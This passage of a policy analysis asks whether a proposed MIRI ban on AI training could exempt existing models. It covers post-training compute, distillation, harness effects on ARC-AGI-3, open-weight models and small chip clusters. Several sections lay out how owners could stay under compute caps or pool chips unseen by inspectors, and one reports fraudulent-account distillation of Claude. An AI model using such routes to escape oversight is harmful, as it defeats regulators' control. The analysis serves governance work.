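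The token count is a better guide than chip time because it measures operations directly, while chip time requires a guess at utilisation. It suggests that R1-Zero took about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of V3's pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that ordinary fine-tuning takes about 1% of pre-training compute, so this very large gain did not require an unusual amount.

MIRI's cap would then permit a single run with 8 to 16 times R1-Zero's training compute, or a run of the same length as R1-Zero's on a model with roughly ten times as many active parameters. R1-Zero's run would fall near 10^22 FLOP, the level at which developers must start to report their runs, and a slightly smaller run would need no approval.

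### The final model needed even less

An intermediate result from R1's training matters more for an exemption than R1-Zero does. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the 800,000 samples and tested it before the last round of reinforcement learning. The model scored 78.1% on AIME and 64.6% on LiveCodeBench, both within two points of the finished R1. Its Codeforces rating was 1746, which the last round raised.

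The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. The usual formula for training compute, 6ND, gives 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a third of MIRI's reporting level and about 2% to 3% of the cap. The run turned V3-Base into a model with almost all of R1's mathematical ability.

Guo and colleagues state that they did this fine-tuning on V3-Base, and Epoch AI understood the process the same way. One survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), instead describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the previous stage's model. If so, the weights would already have contained the effects of an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

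Most of the compute therefore went into finding good answers, and training the model on them took very little. Epoch AI suggested that this is why OpenAI and others keep their models' reasoning secret. DeepSeek also used the samples to improve much smaller models. A cap on each run might prohibit the search for answers, but once someone has the answers, anyone with the base model can repeat the training on them below the reporting level. A ban that began after the samples existed would not prevent this.

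### How returns change as the training grows

R1 shows the effect of one amount of reinforcement learning. A regulator who sets a cap also has to know what five or ten times as much would do. Khatri, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as computation increases:

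R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the score that the curve approaches but never passes. M is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If B = 1, a run with C equal to M achieves 50% of the possible gain, one ten times as large achieves 91%, and one a hundred times as large achieves 99%. A developer who splits a large run into ten small ones therefore gains a lot if the cap is well below M, but ten more runs add almost nothing if the cap is far above M.

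Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run, then extended the run to test the prediction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and a larger mixture-of-experts model for 50,000, and the scores stayed close to the predicted curve. Scores on AIME 2024, which was not part of the training, also rose steadily. Under an exemption, inspectors might be able to approve a small run, fit the curve and estimate how much the model would gain from the full amount of compute before they allowed it.

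A ceiling applies only to one model trained with one method on one set of problems. Some of the design choices that Khatri and colleagues tested changed the ceiling, while others only changed how quickly the model approached it. R1-Zero's scores jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer answers, and more computation under the old settings might never have matched that gain. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft would have to stop developers from finding better settings as well as better algorithms.

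Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model reached a substantially higher ceiling and also did better on AIME, so the owners of the largest exempt models would have the most to gain from further post-training. A fixed FLOP cap offsets part of this advantage, because a larger model uses more FLOP per answer and can therefore generate fewer answers within the cap.

These results don't show what happens when a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. R1's reinforcement learning took about 6% as much chip time as its pre-training, and the ratio was lower when measured in FLOP.

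### Converting the gain into pre-training compute

Heim and Koessler's 5-fold to 20-fold improvement from post-training enhancements is a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well after post-training as a similar model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP does without it, the gain is 10.

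This would be a convenient unit for a treaty because it puts new and existing models on one scale, but it is hard to use. For R1, the calculation requires larger models built in the same way as V3, and DeepSeek has published none. Other companies' models are a poor substitute. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much training compute as V3 but performed much worse, because V3 had a better design and probably better data. Comparing R1 with a larger Llama model would also count those improvements as gains from post-training.

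The answer would also depend on the benchmark. A factor based on AIME would be very large, and one based on SWE-bench Verified might be close to 1. For a ban, the most important tests are those of dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, and the R1 results include none. An average over ordinary benchmarks could hide a large increase in the one ability that a regulator cares about.

### New ability, or ability that was already there

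Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. Some think it mostly draws out abilities the base model already had, by making good answers more frequent. Others think enough of it can create abilities the base model lacked. This is the central question for an exemption, because the answer determines whether an existing model's weights limit what further training can produce.

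DeepSeek's own account gives considerable support to the first view. Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which hard questions and a reliable checker can unlock. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version in Nature, reports that V3-Base was pre-trained on a great deal of mathematical and programming text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. This helped it produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen. The way GRPO works also supports this view, since the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

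The size of the base model also mattered. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers became longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Another experiment complicates this. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps. The result scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary post-trained version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before OpenAI released o1, so it could not have learned from the output of reasoning models. A small model can evidently improve without having trained on such output if its earlier training suits the task.

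During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" also became five to seven times as common in R1-Zero's answers. "Wait" was rare early on and became frequent only after step 8,000. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics test, the model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Supporters of the second view can argue that a model that has learned to check its work and try again can solve problems its predecessor could not. But the base model could already write all of these words and steps, so training may have changed only how often the model combines them.

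A better test is to give both models many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. Researchers call the share of problems solved this way pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will usually fail on its first try, but it has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 tries. If the base model catches up with the trained model as k increases, reinforcement learning has mainly made existing abilities more reliable. If the trained model keeps solving problems that the base model never solves, the training has added new abilities.

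Guo and colleagues published half of this comparison. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME with one attempt and 90.0% with 64, but they gave no 64-attempt score for V3-Base. They also reported that taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. This shows that repeated sampling is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning when nobody can tell which answer is right. GPT-4o may still have produced correct answers that this method discarded because they appeared only a few times.

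Pass@k also has weaknesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess correctly after faulty reasoning. And if a base model solved a problem once in a million attempts, it would be a matter of taste whether to say it had the ability.

### What each answer would mean for a cap

If the base model limits what post-training can achieve, the exemption is safer, because the most dangerous capabilities are already in the model and testers can look for them. Before the ban began, a government could have testers sample each existing model thousands of times on dangerous tasks and have experts or programs pick out the successes. A model that never succeeded would be a reasonable candidate for continued use and some further training. The cap would mainly slow its owner's progress towards a level of capability the government had already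 judged acceptable.

Even on this view, post-training could still be dangerous. If it takes a model from designing a working cyberattack once in a thousand attempts to four times in five, a model of little use to most people becomes a serious threat. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME with roughly a tenth of the compute that MIRI's cap allows, so the cap would do little to stop an owner from making a rare ability reliable.

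If reinforcement learning can keep adding new abilities, tests of the original model are a much weaker guide to what it may become. A developer could train it until it sometimes solved slightly harder problems, use those successes to train it further, and repeat the process. Each run could stay within the compute limit. The exemption would then be safe only if the limit covered all of a model's post-training together and inspectors retested the model after every run.

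The evidence from R1 fits the first view better, but it comes from a short run on a single base model, mostly on school and contest problems, so basing an irreversible decision on it would be unwise. The case against the MIRI draft's figure of 10^23 FLOP is stronger because it holds on either view. If the token count is right, that figure is several times the compute DeepSeek needed to turn a finished model into one of the best reasoning models of its day.

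## What an existing model can still add without being retrained

Governments could avoid the argument over 10^23 FLOP by freezing the weights of existing models, but a frozen model can still become more useful. Its owner can write better software around it or let it work longer on each problem. Other developers can train their own models on its answers, and researchers can use it to look for better training methods. Of all this work, only the FLOP those other developers use for training would count toward a limit on training.

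### The same weights with two different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for OpenAI's flagship model. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other, with the same weights.

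The two set-ups used different harnesses, the programs that show the model each screen, pass on its moves and determine how much of the earlier play it can see. The Standard harness treated every company's models alike and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI built for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record of play when it grew long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

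| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

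The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. A limit on exempt models' inference compute would not have prevented this gain, because the higher score took less compute.

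OpenAI had already seen the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

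These gains look larger than what an owner could add to a frozen model years later. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and already ran them that way in ChatGPT. The Standard harness removed that reasoning, which the models relied on, and the adapter restored it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to show its models at their best, although ARC Prize's own test of Astra is consistent with OpenAI's results.

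New weights raised the score more than the new harness did. With the Standard harness, moving from Sol, which scored 7.8%, to Astra added 55 points, a gain that a ban on training would have prevented. Changing Astra's harness added another 37. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, mixed the two effects by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

The harness results matter more for testing than for capability growth. Suppose a government had decided in July 2026 to exempt only models that scored below some level on a dangerous task. A harness that discarded Sol's reasoning could have made it look about a third as capable as it was in ordinary use. Testers would have to use the best known harness and test again when someone finds a better one.

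How far this carries over to other work is uncertain. ARC Prize cautions that its games are narrow, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games also run for hundreds of moves, so a model does much worse if it loses its earlier reasoning. A model answering a single exam question has no earlier moves to keep track of and would gain little from the adapter. A score of 99.9% is also too close to the maximum to show how much a better harness would add.

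ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra built programs for reading the board, searching for routes and checking its predictions. In one maze game it wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols. An owner could save programs like these and give them to the same model in later sessions, so a frozen model could accumulate a large library of tools over time.

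### How far longer thinking goes

Longer reasoning also raised Astra's score with the Standard harness, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *s1*, using an open model with 32 billion parameters. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". The model then continued and often corrected a mistake. This method, which they call budget forcing, raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

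The gain flattened by the sixth "Wait". Blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead told it to use up to 512 steps, it exceeded this text limit on 12 of the 30 problems and its score fell sharply.

Running separate attempts side by side avoids the length limit. Muennighoff and colleagues ran 16 at a time, with a second model scoring the partial solutions, and this improved results more than further lengthening a single attempt. They also gave 64 attempts to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they had started from, and took the most common answer, but it still did worse than the version they had trained for less than half an hour. This suggests that a freeze would prevent some improvements that extra inference could not provide, at least for that model.

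Longer thinking also helps less when the model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) evaluated 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that longer thinking was not yet effective for tasks that rely heavily on factual knowledge. An owner could partly make up for this by connecting the model to a search engine.

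*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) is more optimistic about inference, arguing that developers can improve performance by moving compute from training to search, in which a model proposes many candidate solutions and a program scores them. A training ban would encourage this shift by freeing chips that companies had meant to use for training. Search works best on problems where a program can score the results, as in code and mathematics, and AI research has many problems of that kind.

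### Passing ability on to another model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning ability to six existing open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company fine-tuned each model on the same 800,000 samples it had used for R1, going through the set two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this fine-tuning took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, as estimated with the formula 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens).

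Muennighoff and colleagues used far less. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each, and picked 1,000 that were well formatted, hard and varied. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. MIRI's figures imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the run took about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report.

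| Model | Distilled examples | FLOP for distillation | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | – | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 2 × 10^21 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | – | – | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 79.8% | 71.5% |

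The s1 model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, at competition mathematics but scored well below it on doctoral-level science. The choice of training examples mattered more than their number. Training on a random 1,000 gave a score of only 36.7% on AIME, while training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and did about as well as training on the chosen 1,000. The researchers used existing models to help choose the examples. Two Qwen models attempted every question so that the researchers could discard the easy ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts and sorted the questions by subject.

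Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, so the student model must have learned mainly how to work through a problem. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that its pre-training data already contained plenty of reasoning and that fine-tuning just activated the ability. This fits the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has.

If they are right, distillation with little compute works only when the student already has good pre-training, so a limit on new models still restricts who can benefit. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows a good deal of pre-training. A new model with 32 billion parameters could train on about 5 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters could train on nearly 24 trillion, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek used for V3.

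The distilled model with 7 billion parameters is therefore a useful guide to what a new model within the limit could learn from an existing one. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that its AIME 2024 scores ranged from 42% to 62% in repeated tests, depending on the random seed, a number that sets the chance element in a model's answers. V3, with its ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%, although its pre-training used more than three times the permitted compute. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled model scored between 52% and 59%, at best matching V3. The comparison somewhat favours the distilled model, because DeepSeek started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and about half of the 800,000 samples were mathematical.

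The limit misses this transfer because it counts only the student's own training, not the pre-training and reinforcement learning DeepSeek had already done. In reinforcement learning, a model gets one score for a whole attempt, whereas a student trained on a written solution gets the correct next token at every step. Distilling into the 7-billion-parameter model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/2,000 of the limit on a new model.

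On AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 7 points below its teacher, R1, and s1-32B scored about 3 points below its teacher, Gemini. If every teacher were frozen, newcomers could approach the strongest exempt model in some skills but would then have no better model to copy. An owner could raise this limit a little by having the teacher attempt each problem many times and keeping only the correct answers, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning samples. The student would then train on better answers than the teacher usually gives.

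### Distillation from closed models

Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, even if its owner keeps the weights private. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The smallest collection is 150 times the size of the s1 training set, although exchanges vary in length and nobody outside the companies knows how many were used for training.

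DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Written-out reasoning would provide training examples even when a provider hides the model's real reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek staff had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs.

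This is good evidence that companies will distil closed models on a large scale if they can, but it does not show how much they gain. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it gives no before-and-after scores. It competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Outsiders also cannot examine the internet addresses, payment patterns and request data it used to trace the accounts.

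Providers can also detect distillation on this scale. Anthropic reports that coordinated accounts sent near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, and it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. Providers can therefore make distillation slower and more expensive. But they would find it very hard to distinguish a careful developer who needed only 1,000 good examples from an ordinary customer.

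### Exempt models as researchers

An exempt model can also help people find better ways of training, even if it is frozen, as long as someone runs it. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which rates the company's research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

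Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents, or copies of the model working on their own tasks, were active at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so it is a self-assessment.

Leading a quarter of the work is not the same as speeding research up by a quarter. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

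S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. If the work Claude leads had taken 26% of the time and now took none, S would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. If the tasks that people and Claude share had taken another 64% of the time and now went twice as fast, S would rise to 1 / (0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4. The index records who does the work, not how long it takes, so it is compatible with either figure.

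Some of the remaining steps already slow down the rest. Human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's account of a report the company published in June 2026. Experiments are another bottleneck, because AI researchers, however many there were, could not have produced the reinforcement learning curves of Khatri and colleagues without running the training.

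Outside tests measure what the models can do. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, cites a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. The report also cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

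Research is probably the most serious of these gaps in a ban that permits use. A better training method lets every developer do more under the same limits, whereas better software improves one model and distillation spreads capabilities the teacher model already has. The MIRI draft forbids much of this research, whoever does it. Exempt models would make that harder to enforce, because a company could dismiss most of its researchers and still have thousands of agents doing similar work. Those agents would look like permitted inference to an inspector monitoring the chips.

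The experiments would be easier to catch, since new methods need trial runs. But the draft exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from reporting, and s1's experiments show that runs hundreds of times smaller than that can produce useful discoveries about post-training.

### The case for leaving use alone

Supporters of an exemption can point out that most of the measured gains have a ceiling. The s1 model stopped improving after its reasoning was extended a few times, its teacher set a rough limit on what it could learn, and the largest jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from running the model as its maker intended. If nobody may change the weights, engineers should eventually find the best harness and tools, and progress would slow. Opponents can reply that each result covers only one method. Nobody had tried budget forcing on o1-type models before 2025, and a frozen model would remain available to anyone who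 thought of another method.

They can also argue that limits on use would burden more people than a ban on training. A ban mainly affects developers and takes away improvements that people do not yet have, while limits on use would affect everyone who relies on the models for work, medicine or study. Inspectors might also have to read what people ask the models. A general restriction could impose these burdens and still fail, since a limit on inference compute would not have stopped the gain from Astra's better harness.

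The cost argument is much weaker against a restriction on AI research alone. A few companies do most of that work, and one of them already screens it. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's internal agents before it takes effect, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Anthropic built the monitor to catch misbehaving agents. Adapting it to recognise forbidden research would be difficult because code for a banned training method looks much like other code, but it would not require anyone to read the public's conversations.

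## Models whose weights are already public

Anthropic can monitor its agents because it controls how they run. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control for good. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these developers can no longer monitor use, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, cut off users or withdraw the model.

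The weights of a model with 106 billion parameters take up about 212 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A government could order websites to remove the file, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have a working copy.

Inspectors would also struggle to detect people using these copies. One person running a small model draws about as much power as someone playing a video game, far less than a training cluster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. The largest open models need more hardware. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, slightly more than eight H100 chips can hold but well within the capacity of 16, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

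Governments could still stop cloud companies from offering these models and businesses from building on them. That would greatly reduce overt use, but it would do little to stop anyone who kept a copy and ignored the law. Some use of published models would therefore continue under any ban, whatever its rules for private ones.

### How far published models trail the frontier

The Chinese models GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, are among the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that both can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

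| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber only, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI based its May estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong,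 suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks show. On that basis, the general lag could be eight months to a year.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short cyber tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. In 2025, AISI had measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI had not yet tested whether open models could match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that the two institutes later found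 Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind.

On the cutoff date, the public would already have open-weight models about as capable as the best closed models from several months to a year earlier. If a government waited for a closed model to prove dangerous, it would have about that long before a similar model could be downloaded.

Training replacements for many of these models would also be illegal. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly ten times MIRI's limit for new models. Published models can already do harm without further training. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

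### INTELLECT-3: an outsider improves a published model

Anyone with the weights can also train them further. Z.ai published the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. Prime Intellect, a company that had no part in making it, trained it further. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the process and results.

They first fine-tuned the model on public collections of worked solutions, many of them written by a later version of DeepSeek-R1, so this stage was partly distillation. They then fine-tuned it on examples of tool use and finished with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. During this last stage, their software sorted problems by difficulty and discarded any that the model always or never solved.

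INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, 88.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.3% on the LiveCodeBench programming test. Senghaas and colleagues, who ran these tests themselves, put the LiveCodeBench score 8% above that of Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same model. This comparison does not measure the full gain over the base model, but it shows that an outsider can match or beat the original developer's post-training. Z.ai therefore could not have limited the model's abilities by stopping its own post-training early.

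The whole project, including trial runs, took two months on 512 NVIDIA H200 chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so the most the chips could have done is:

512 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 26 times MIRI's cap of 10^23 on further training, but reaching it would require every chip to work at full speed for two months. At 23% utilisation, the rate Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the total would be 6 × 10^23. It would fall below the cap only if utilisation were under about 4%.

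Token counts suggest that the training behind the released model was much smaller. With 12 billion active parameters, fine-tuning takes about 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token and reinforcement learning about 10^11, so Prime Intellect would have had to process more than a trillion tokens to reach the cap. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on samples totaling 4.3 billion tokens. Prime Intellect probably used far more than that, but is unlikely to have used hundreds of times more. Much of the chip time probably went to trial runs and waiting.

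The released model was therefore probably within the cap, and the MIRI draft would have allowed its training if inspectors approved. Inspectors would have known about the project because it used 512 chips, 32 times as many as the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. The cluster rule would do more than the cap to control a project like this.

### What 16 chips can do

Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100 chips partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They also doubted that inspectors could enforce a much lower limit. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those under 100 to be hard to find.

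To estimate what an unmonitored cluster could do, they assume that each H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

| Training computation | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting and approval begin | 7.3 days | 15 days |
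| 10^23 FLOP | Limit for an existing model | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Limit for a new model | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues argue that reaching the limit for new models in secret is somewhat impractical because it would take two years. They do not make this argument for the cap on existing models, where it would fail because someone with 16 chips and a downloaded model could pass the cap of 10^23 FLOP in two and a half months. Making that take two years would require a threshold of 1.6 chips, which is far too low to enforce. They mention possibly lowering the threshold to 8 chips, but this would only double the time to five months.

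They call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", and actual post-training has been much slower. The next table compares the time their assumptions imply with the chip time developers recorded, converted to time on 16 chips.

| Training | Estimated FLOP | 16 chips, at the assumed speed | 16 chips, from recorded chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 26 minutes | 26 minutes |
| R1-Zero | About 10^22 | 7 days | 263 days |
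| INTELLECT-3, with trial runs | No more than 2.6 × 10^24 | No more than 5.2 years | 5.3 years |

The figures in the s1 row match because its FLOP estimate comes from its chip time. R1-Zero's figures differ widely. Its operation count implies that 16 chips could repeat the training in a week, but at DeepSeek's actual pace they would take almost nine months. Someone repeating INTELLECT-3 could skip most of the trial runs because Prime Intellect published its training software, problems and full recipe.

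Memory is another obstacle, because sixteen H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes. A common method of training every weight needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,700 gigabytes for GLM-4.5-Air and nearly 11,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The owner could keep part of this in ordinary computer memory, but that would slow training.

A chip-based regime could therefore prevent further pre-training on trillions of tokens, because training DeepSeek-V3 on even one trillion more would take 16 chips over five months at the assumed speed. It could also prevent most large reinforcement learning runs on the biggest open models. Small fine-tuning runs, including distillation on the scale of s1, would still be possible, and modest fine-tuning can weaken an open model's safeguards.

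Reinforcement learning on small models also falls below the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP. Senghaas and colleagues taught a model with 4 billion parameters to do web research by fine-tuning it on 884 examples and then running 122 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts per step. This training would have reached the reporting level only if each attempt had run to about 5 million tokens. Runs like R1-Zero's fall in between, and a patient owner might manage one on 16 chips if the model were small enough.

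### What could make small clusters more powerful

Several owners could pool their chips over the internet. Reinforcement learning suits this because most of the chips can spend their time generating answers. In INTELLECT-3's training, one group of chips generated answers while another updated the weights. The first group kept generating with slightly old weights until new ones arrived. The generating machines did not need to coordinate with each other, so adding more of them increased output in proportion.

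A distant site would only need to download new weights occasionally and send back its answers. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each download would be about 64 gigabytes and take about nine minutes on a 1 gigabit per second connection. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) had already reported using reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on computers around the world.

Updating the weights is harder to spread out. INTELLECT-3's cluster used 400-gigabit-per-second connections to do it. The MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster if their connections are faster than 25 gigabits per second, a sixteenth of that speed. The draft also covers slower groups of chips if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together". Ten owners with 16 chips each would therefore break the law by cooperating, but inspectors would have to find the group from ordinary internet traffic or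 an informer. The group could pass 10^23 FLOP in about a week at MIRI's assumed computing speed, though that speed would be very hard to reach over the internet.

Cheaper fine-tuning methods mainly reduce the need for memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices, whose product is added to a large one:

W′ = W + BA

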